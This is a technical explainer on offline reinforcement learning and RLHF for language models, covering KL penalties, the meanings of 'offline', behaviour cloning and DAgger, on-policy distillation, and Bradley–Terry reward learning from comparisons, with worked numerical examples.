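# Offline reinforcement learning from preferences and its link to RLHF for language models

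## Language models as policies, and what "offline" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists two others: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

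Offline reinforcement learning developed largely separately from RLHF. It aims to learn good behaviour from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as medical records or driving logs, without trying anything out during training. The two subjects overlap because RLHF usually also starts from a fixed record, a set of comparisons in which people marked the better of two responses. Published papers disagree about whether this makes RLHF a kind of offline reinforcement learning, and much of the disagreement is about terminology.

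### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly takes an *action* in some situation, called the *state*. For a robot arm, the state might be the position of its joints and of a cup on the table, and the action a command to its motors. The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution d₀ over starting states, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a *reward* function r that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

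A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The probability of a trajectory is a product in which the policy and the world take turns:

p(trajectory) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The goal is the policy with the highest expected reward: the total reward of each trajectory, averaged with these probabilities as weights.

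A case small enough to work by hand has one prompt and three possible responses. Response A is a good answer, B is a vague one and C is wrong. A language model fresh from supervised fine-tuning gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their true rewards, meaning what people would think of them on full consideration, are 1, 0 and −1. The model's expected reward is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.4.

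A policy that always gave A would score 1. Finding that policy would be trivial if training could use the true rewards, but RLHF uses only people's comparisons.

### A response as one action, or as many

The example treats a whole response as a single action. This setting is called a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set up RLHF this way, with the prompt x as the state and the response y as the action. They note that a Markov decision process with one step and no transitions is exactly a contextual bandit.

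But a language model does not produce a response in one go. It produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write this out as a Markov decision process in its own right. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends that token to the text. The process stops when the model emits a special end token. The probability of a response is then the product of its token probabilities:

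π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The transition terms in the robot's formula drop out here because appending a token has only one possible result, so each term equals 1. The possible texts form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a branch for every choice of token. Suppose A and B start with the same token and C starts with a different one. The model gives the shared first token a probability of 0.9. At the next fork, the branch towards A has probability 5/9 and the branch towards B has probability 4/9. Multiplying along the branches recovers the probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and C keeps its 0.1. The bandit gives the complete texts the same probabilities as the tree but omits the individual token choices.

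In offline reinforcement learning, a designer who has only a robot's log does not know where an untried action would have led or how good the result would have been. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an offline learner cannot test such counterfactual predictions by trying them. With text, the state that follows from adding a token is known, and anyone can compute exactly how likely a given model is to produce any given response. Only the reward is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the lack of dynamics to explore as the main appeal of the bandit view. This simplification holds for a single response. When a model calls an outside tool or receives the user's next message, the new text comes from outside the model, so the transitions are uncertain again.

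One drawback of the bandit view is that it gives the entire response a single score, so a long answer with one bad sentence scores low with no indication of where the fault lies. Work on control problems usually assumes instead that a trajectory's reward is a sum over its steps, which lets the learned reward spread credit along the way. Practice with language models mixes the two views. In standard RLHF, the learned reward treats the response as one action and arrives only at the final token, but the optimiser that uses it works token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call a contradiction.

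### The three stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the usual reference for the full procedure. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the pretrained model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a *reward model* to the rankings. This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score; a standard statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the contractors' choices. In the third stage, the SFT model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each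 answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model in small steps, making tokens more likely when the outcome was better than expected and less likely when it was worse. Throughout this stage, a penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from the SFT model, which here serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref.

### KL divergence

That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt,

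KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose training moves the example policy from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Response A is now 1.6 times as likely as before, and ln 1.6 is 0.470. B is half as likely, and ln 0.5 is −0.693. C has no weight in the new policy and adds nothing. So

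KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.8 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.693) ≈ 0.237,

while the expected reward has risen from 0.4 to 0.8. Going all the way to a policy that always answers A would bring the reward to 1 and the divergence to ln 2, about 0.693. The last 0.2 of reward thus costs nearly twice as much divergence as the 0.4 before it. RLHF trades one against the other by maximising the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where the weight β sets how much a departure from the reference policy costs.

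The order of the two policies matters. Swapped, the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite in the same example, because π_ref gives C a probability of 0.1 and the new policy gives it none. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call the version in the RLHF objective the reverse KL. They point out that evaluating it requires fresh samples from the policy in training, because it is an average over responses drawn from π, while stored samples from π_ref are enough for the swapped version.

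The divergence also fits the token view. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens, and a penalty on the whole response equals the sum of penalties on its tokens. Ouyang and colleagues can therefore describe their environment as a bandit and apply the penalty per token without contradiction.

### Three questions behind the word "offline"

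In reinforcement learning, "offline" has a fairly settled meaning. Levine and colleagues distinguish three settings. In online learning, each version of the policy learns from experience it gathers itself. In off-policy learning, each version adds its experience to a growing store, and training draws on the whole store, including data from older versions. In offline learning, another policy collects the data once, and training uses only those data, without interacting with the environment. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the older term "batch" reinforcement learning because it can also refer to methods that keep collecting data, one batch at a time.

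A robot's log holds the action, its result and its reward in a single record, so to say that the log is fixed is to say everything. RLHF breaks the record up. People judge some responses, a reward model extends their judgements to any response whatever, and the language model can write new responses at the cost of some computing. At least three questions then need separate answers:

- Did the responses that people wrote or judged exist before training of the policy began?
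- Did people supply their labels before it began?
- Does the policy generate responses while it trains?

Either the behaviour or the labels can be fixed in advance while the other is collected during training. In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) mention work in which the learner starts from stored, unlabelled behaviour and asks an expert to label selected pairs as it trains. RLHF with PPO instead uses labels collected beforehand and generates new responses during training.

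The table applies the questions to six methods. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of a policy from demonstrations, and SFT is the same method applied to a pretrained language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes iterative DPO, in which each round trains the policy on the comparisons collected so far, samples a large batch of new pairs from the resulting policy, and has people or another model label them for the next round.

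| Method | Responses exist beforehand? | Labels exist beforehand? | Policy generates during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | Yes: the demonstrations are the human input | No |
| SFT | Yes | Yes: the demonstrations again | No |
| Classic offline reinforcement learning | Yes: logged actions | Yes: logged rewards, often not from people | No |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iterative DPO | Only those of the first round | Only those of the first round | Yes, between rounds |
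| RLHF with PPO | Yes for the reward model, no for the policy updates | Yes, in the usual form | Yes, throughout |

Most rows would look the same under any definition of "offline", but researchers disagree about the last one.

One group of papers defines "offline" by how the preference data is collected. Xu and colleagues place RLHF for language models within offline preference-based reinforcement learning, where the learner works from preference labels gathered in advance. Zhu and colleagues call it a special case of reward learning from pre-collected data. Xie and colleagues classify the whole procedure, reward model plus PPO, as offline RLHF because it involves no active data collection. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) sorts methods by how the reward model gets its data, and so lists InstructGPT as offline. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states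 this usage most clearly. It defines offline RLHF as the setting where every response in the log comes from the starting policy and the fitted reward does not affect what the log contains. In online RLHF, as it defines the term, the responses and labels of each round come from the policy that the earlier rounds produced.

Other papers classify a method as online or offline by what the policy trains on. Song and colleagues call PPO online and DPO offline, while noting that both start from the same fixed set of preferences. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise counts the original RLHF as online because RLHF trains on samples from the current policy. The two groups of papers therefore give the same algorithm opposite labels.

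Both uses of "offline" are valid, but one concerns whether training collects new human preferences, and the other concerns whether the policy trains on its own outputs. RLHF with PPO is as offline as DPO in the first sense, but online in the second. Suppose that labellers in the running example only compared A with B. DPO trains only on that pair. Under PPO, the policy will sometimes write C, and training will use the reward model's score for it. No person has judged C, so the score is extrapolated from judgments of A and B and may be wrong. Iterative DPO could show C to a labeller to find out.

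In an early paper on RLHF for language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used "online" and "offline" only to describe how they collected human labels, not where the policy's training responses came from. In their offline runs, they trained the reward model once, on labeled samples from the original model. In their online runs, they kept collecting labels on the changing policy's output and retrained the reward model 19 more times. In both cases, they used PPO to train the policy on two million newly generated responses. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest calling learning *on-policy* when the responses come from the current model and *off-policy* when they come from elsewhere. By that definition, RLHF with PPO is on-policy, and SFT and ordinary DPO are off-policy.

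"Offline" can describe either the data or the policy optimisation. *Offline data* are responses and labels that exist before training, with none added during it. *Offline policy optimisation* trains a policy on a fixed dataset without sampling from that policy. DPO in its basic form is offline in both respects. RLHF with PPO learns its reward from offline data and then optimises the policy on-policy. InstructGPT fits this description only approximately, since Ouyang and colleagues report that a minority of their comparisons were between outputs of models already trained with PPO.

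## Imitating demonstrations: behaviour cloning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of RLHF, trains the language model to imitate example answers, without comparisons or a reward. Engineers have trained vehicles and robots this way since the 1980s and found that a small error early in a task can lead to larger ones later, a characteristic weakness of the method. It is less obvious that language models share it.

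### One loss under two names

Behaviour cloning starts from demonstrations, each a record of states and the actions that the demonstrator took in them. It looks for the policy that makes those actions most probable, usually by minimising the logarithmic loss

L_BC(π) = − Σ ln π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every state and action in the data. The usual loss for SFT is

L_SFT(π) = − Σ Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

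where the outer sum runs over the demonstrations and the inner one over the tokens of each response. In the token view of a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token, which turns the first formula into the second. The inner sum also equals ln π(y | x), so treating the whole response as one action gives the same loss again. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that pretraining fits the formula too. Predicting the next token of ordinary text amounts to cloning whoever wrote the text.

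Suppose ten people answer the prompt in the running example, and five write A, four write B and one writes C. The total loss on these demonstrations is lowest, at 9.4, when the model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as the example's SFT model does. That model has an expected reward of 0.4. A policy that gave A a probability of 0.98, and B and C 0.01 each, would have an expected reward of 0.97 but a loss of 23.1, so training on the demonstrations favours the SFT model despite its lower expected reward.

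SFT datasets have grown far beyond InstructGPT's 13,000 training prompts. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, put current ones at up to hundreds of billions of tokens, often distilled from other models. To see how much the demonstrations contribute by themselves, they trained randomly initialised models on SFT data alone. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 3.2 million worked maths answers solved 43% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. Pretrained models given the same SFT scored 8 to 20 percentage points higher across the tests. At this scale, imitation can evidently teach a good deal of skill as well as format.

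### Compounding error

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will receive the same kind of examples in use as in training. A cloned policy violates this assumption because its own actions affect which state comes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

The argument is short. Take a task of H steps in which each bad step costs 1, and a policy that errs with probability ε at each step when it is in states the demonstrator visits. After its first error, the policy may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it gets everything wrong from then on. An error at the first step then spoils H steps, an error at the second spoils H − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

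ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2,

which is never more than H²ε. If errors did not affect later states, the cost would be only Hε.

Suppose a cloned driving policy makes a steering error at 1% of steps, and any error puts the car off the road. The human demonstrators never left the road, so the policy has not learned how to get back, and the car stays off. A second policy also errs at 1% of steps but has learned to return to the road in one step. The table gives the expected number of steps off the road under each policy.

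| Length of drive | Cloned policy | Policy that can recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 20 steps | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| 100 steps | 37.2 | 1.00 |

Doubling the drive from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the cloned policy's time off the road by 3.7, close to the factor of four expected from quadratic growth. The growth slows on longer drives because the time off the road cannot exceed the length of the drive.

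### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

The second policy in the table needs training data from off the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to get it, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
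2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds of DAgger, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by about uHε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger helps when mistakes are recoverable, as they are for the car, where u is 1 and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive. If the road ran along a cliff, one error could ruin the whole drive, so u would be as large as H and the bound would be quadratic again.

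Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert supplying the steering. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one.

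Their third test is closer to language. A program read handwritten words one character at a time, using its last guess to help with the next. It got 82% of characters right when it ignored the previous character, 83.6% when trained with the correct previous character supplied, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is modest, and Ross and colleagues note that only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier guesses.

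### Does length hurt language models in the same way?

At first sight, text seems poorly suited to imitation, because a wrong token stays in the context and every later token depends on it. During training the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's previous tokens, but in use it continues from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and some have suggested that it fundamentally limits models that predict one token at a time.

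Foster and colleagues give the main theoretical argument against that view. The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. They start instead from the number of demonstrations, n, and ask how likely the trained policy is to depart from the expert anywhere in a run. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's shortfall in expected reward is at most

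8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn and N is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length H does not appear. With R = 1, a thousand candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.085 for tasks of ten steps and of ten thousand.

This is possible because the logarithmic loss adds up over a whole demonstration. Suppose the cloned car gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 0.99. Its loss is then about 1 on a demonstration of 100 steps and about 10 on one of 1,000 steps, while a perfect copy of the expert would have a loss of 0. Longer demonstrations therefore penalise the same error rate more heavily, so training pushes the error rate lower. A loss that only counts wrong actions gives a similar guarantee if training fits the data perfectly, but Foster and colleagues show that even a slightly imperfect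 fit can bring back the dependence on length.

The result needs three conditions:

- The total reward has a fixed maximum, however long the task. One mark for a correct final answer meets this condition. If every step can earn a reward of its own, the bound grows in proportion to H.
- Longer tasks do not require a larger set of candidate policies. It helps that a transformer, the usual network behind language models, applies the same parameters at every token.
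- The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Theorists call this *realisability*.

An expert that is a language model or a group of human writers normally varies its answers. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations, but it still does not depend on length if the maximum reward is fixed. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on these guarantees in general without further assumptions about the set of policies.

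Their experiments support the theory better in control than in text. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps, and the gap between the cloned policy and the expert stayed flat or shrank. In the text task, a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that each closed in the right order, and the gap grew with length. They attribute this to the second condition, because longer strings need a more complex policy. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, did rise with length. This explanation is plausible, but longer strings were still harder to imitate in their only language task. The theorem rules out length as a cause in its own right, but long tasks may still be harder to learn.

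### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The third condition fails most often in practice. Developers routinely train small models on the output of much larger ones, and a small model may be unable to reproduce a large one's reasoning. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that this limitation, rather than compounding error, is the main reason interactive imitation has an advantage.

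They first built experts that the student could certainly represent. They took a base model, improved it with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles or maths problems, and used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. SFT on the expert's answers brought the student up to the expert's level. An interactive method, in which the expert scored the student's own answers, did no better and was no faster. SFT fell well short when the student learned from a source it might not be able to match, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the school maths problems used in one comparison.

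The experiment is evidence against compounding error as a general explanation, since SFT students wrote long chains of reasoning without any visible penalty. It is weaker evidence that what matters is whether the student can represent the expert's policy. A student can represent the policy of an expert trained further from the student's own base model, but such an expert also writes much as the student already does. A large difference in style could slow SFT even when the student could in principle learn the expert's policy.

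Their theoretical argument clarifies the mechanism and holds even for single-step tasks. Suppose an expert model solves a maths problem by a shortcut in 99 of 100 demonstrations and by trial and error in the other one. A small student model can learn trial and error but not the shortcut, so nearly all of the demonstrations are useless to it. Zhang and colleagues measure this mismatch with the largest ratio, across responses, of the probability that the best available student policy gives a response to the probability that the expert gives it. If the best student always used trial and error, the ratio would be 1/0.01 = 100. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to this ratio, whatever offline method the student uses.

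Interaction avoids the shortage of useful examples because the student writes trial-and-error solutions itself and the expert only has to judge them. If the expert assigns a probability of 0.01 to a sound solution of this kind and 0.0001 to a faulty one, the logarithms are −4.6 and −9.2, so the sound solution scores clearly higher even though both scores are low. This works only if the expert assigns higher probabilities to correct responses than to incorrect ones among responses it would seldom write, and nothing guarantees that it does.

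### On-policy distillation

Developers call this kind of training *on-policy distillation*. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output or the probabilities of another, the teacher. In the on-policy form, the student writes a response, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. The usual objective is to minimise

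KL(π ‖ π_teacher),

averaged over prompts. Up to a constant, SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the same divergence with the policies in the opposite order, KL(π_teacher ‖ π). As with the KL penalty in RLHF, the on-policy version needs fresh responses from the model in training.

In the running example, responses A and B share their first token, and the student then branches towards the vague answer B with probability 4/9. Suppose a teacher would pick the shared token with probability 0.98 and then branch towards B with probability 0.05. When the student writes B, the logarithm of the teacher's probability over the student's is ln(0.98/0.9) ≈ 0.09 at the first token and ln(0.05/0.444) ≈ −2.2 at the second token, where the answers diverge. The teacher's scores therefore show which token was the mistake, whereas a single reward for the whole response would not.

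On-policy distillation is close to DAgger. In both methods, the learner reaches states by its own actions and an expert corrects it there. DAgger stores all its past data, but on-policy distillation typically uses only fresh samples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same connection to imitation learning. In DAgger the expert can be a person, such as an instructor who tells a learner driver to steer left. On-policy distillation needs a probability for every token in thousands of half-finished answers, which no person can state, so the teacher has to be a model that has already been trained.

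With a good teacher, the method can require little computing. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cites a report from the Qwen team, Alibaba's language-model group, that it reached a leading maths score with roughly a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning took. But results depend heavily on the choice of teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with two different 7-billion-parameter teachers. One raised the model's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME from 25.0% to 32.8%, the other only to 27.1%. Size is also a poor guide to choosing a teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes evidence from ordinary distillation that small students often learn more from the shorter reasoning of smaller teachers than from the long reasoning of large ones.

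Compounding error is a natural concern for agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Several recent methods shorten the student's runs or let the teacher take some of the turns, on the assumption that the student's mistakes eventually lead it into states where the teacher's scores are only noise. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tests this assumption by letting the teacher take over from late states where it and the student disagree most. The teacher could still finish tasks, and in every environment it did better than the student had done from the same states. Any fault is therefore more likely to lie in using the teacher's token probabilities as the score than in the teacher's ability to act.

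*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) provides evidence of how this can happen. It takes 100 cases per benchmark in which a student agent had made an error and not corrected it, and has the teacher produce the next action. With Qwen3-8B as the student, the action was appropriate 80.2% of the time when the teacher wrote all of it, but only 56.2% when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and the first half of the student's command. With a larger student, the rate fell similarly, from 83.8% to 60.2%. DAgger asks the expert for a complete action in the learner's state, whereas token-level distillation often asks the teacher for the next word of a sentence it would never have begun. If the student has started a bad command, the teacher's best continuation may just be to carry on with it.

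### What imitation leaves out

Cloning and distillation both reward resemblance, which is only loosely related to quality. Suppose the expert always answers A, and two students each answer A 90% of the time. Otherwise, the first gives a vague answer B and the second gives a wrong answer C. If A, B and C earn rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the students' expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. Yet both have a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.105, per demonstration, so the loss does not distinguish a harmless departure from a serious one. Interaction does not fix this on its own. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) observes that earlier interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action is, and extends them to use it.

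A model can differ noticeably from the one it imitates without performing much worse. Zhang and colleagues compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The two differed by 29 percentage points in how often their answers contained the word "wait", and by about as much in the distribution of answer lengths, but by only 5.5 points in their scores on AIME problems. Much of what the student failed to copy was evidently style, but a logarithmic loss penalises a missing "wait" in the same way as a wrong digit.

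Imitation also copies faults, so if some demonstrations are vague or wrong, the model learns to be vague or wrong at the same rate, as with the ten answers at the start of this section. *OPMD* (2026), a paper on distillation, likewise warns that a student model can copy its teacher's errors and biases. Filtering out bad demonstrations or giving them less weight would help, but requires a judgement of quality from outside the demonstrations.

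### Is the demonstrator a ceiling?

The common claim that imitation can never do better than the demonstrator is nearly true as a statement about the loss. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrators' distribution of answers, and such a model earns exactly their average reward, 0.4 in the running example. Any policy with a higher reward therefore has a higher loss. On-policy distillation has the same property, since its objective reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher.

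The claim fails in at least two ways once the model is in use. First, the model can combine the expertise of different demonstrators. If a doctor writes the medical demonstrations and a lawyer writes the legal ones, a model that copies both faithfully will outperform each of them on the full range of questions, though it will not beat the doctor at medicine.

The second depends on how the model picks its answers. Suppose each of the ten writers in the example would write A half of the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. Each then earns 0.4 on average, and so does a model that samples from its learned probabilities. If a developer instead has the model always choose its most probable token, it picks the token shared by A and B, follows the more likely branch to A, and earns 1 every time. Choosing this way is in effect a vote among noisy demonstrators, and it lets the model do better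 than any of them. Similarly, with continuous actions, if many drivers steer correctly on average but each wobbles, a policy fitted to their average steering can drive more smoothly than they do.

Both forms of averaging depend on the errors being scattered. If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average steers into the tree. Voting fails in a similar way when many writers share a bad habit. Suppose vague answers are common, so that the writers produce B 50% of the time, A 40% and C 10% as before. Sampling from the model now earns 0.3. Always taking the likelier branch, which beat the demonstrators in the first case, now gives B every time and earns 0, which is worse than all of them.

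The demonstrations record how often people write A and B, but not whether an answer is common because it is good or because it is easy. To find out, someone has to compare the two answers and judge which is better.

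## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, but a judgement such as "A is better than B" does not include one. Reward learning estimates the reward with a statistical model that treats each choice as the result of a hidden reward plus random error. Training fits the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### From choices to scores

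Suppose a person watches two clips of a simulated robot. Each clip shows a trajectory segment, which is a short run of states and actions. The standard assumption is that the value of a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps:

R = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + …

People do not always pick the clip with the higher sum, so the model adds an error to each value. The person perceives R₁ + ε₁ for the first clip and R₂ + ε₂ for the second, and picks the larger. The first clip therefore wins whenever ε₂ − ε₁ is less than R₁ − R₂. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the next step to the economics of choice. If the two errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then

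P(clip 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the model to train a neural network r on people's choices between clips. The network's parameters are adjusted to minimise the cross-entropy loss

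L(r) = − Σ ln P(the chosen clip wins),

where the sum runs over all comparisons. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the choices people actually made.

With language models, people usually compare two complete responses to the same prompt. Each response has a single reward, so there is nothing to add up:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

The loss has the same form, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that minimising it is logistic regression on reward differences. The reward network is often a copy of the language model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the layer producing token probabilities is usually replaced with one that produces a single number.

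In the running example, A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The gap of 1 between A and B means that A should win 73% of their comparisons, and the gap of 2 between A and C means that A should win 88%. If 100 labellers compare A with B and 73 choose A, a reward model that gives both the same reward has an average loss of 0.693. The loss falls to 0.583 with a gap of 1, then rises to 0.667 with a gap of 2, because the model then gives too low a probability to the 27 votes for B. Fitting therefore recovers a gap of about 1 from the labellers' choices, without numerical ratings.

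Labellers can also rank several responses at once, as InstructGPT's did. Zhu and colleagues analyse this case with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats ranking as choosing the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. The ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 0.49, which is the probability of choosing A first (0.665) times that of then choosing B over C (0.731). InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the right reward, but that fitting whole rankings gives a less variable estimate when there are many rankings.

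### What comparisons leave open

The model depends only on differences between rewards, so rewards of 101, 100 and 99 for A, B and C predict the same choices as 1, 0 and −1. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 5 for an answer about tax law and 3 for an answer about cooking does not show that the tax answer is better.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether this kind of ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. It is therefore harmless for training a policy, since adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change which response is best. It would matter if the scores were used to find the prompts that a model handles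 worst. Developers who want a unique reward function can fix the constant by convention. Zeng and colleagues set the reward of one reference action in advance, and Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to an average of zero.

Adding a constant to the reward can make the wrong policy optimal in control tasks, where the agent receives a reward at every step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing episodes of variable length. Standard RLHF avoids it because the learned reward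 is given once per response, whatever the response's length.

The scale of the reward is also a convention, because gaps are expressed in units of the assumed noise. If the errors were twice as spread out, the same 73% would imply a gap of 2. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the gap, since people make some mistakes even on obvious comparisons. On that assumption, 73% implies a gap of 1.13, and no response can win more than 95% of the time. Scale matters in RLHF because the reward is weighed against the KL penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

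Without noise in the labels, the size of a reward gap could not be measured. If all 100 labellers chose A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the data would show only that A is better. Knox and colleagues show why a ranking alone may not be enough. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet people who always prefer the better outcome would rank the prize first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases.

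Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for language only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best of several candidate responses, but the result of optimizing the RLHF objective also depends on how far apart the rewards are.

### Collecting comparisons while the agent trains

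Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind ran three processes in parallel. The agent trained to maximise the learned reward, a human compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward network trained on all the comparisons so far. To choose which pairs to show the human, they prioritised those on which an ensemble of reward networks disagreed most.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced agents nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback scored higher than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned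 to do backflips, a task with no existing score, without a demonstration or a hand-written reward. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

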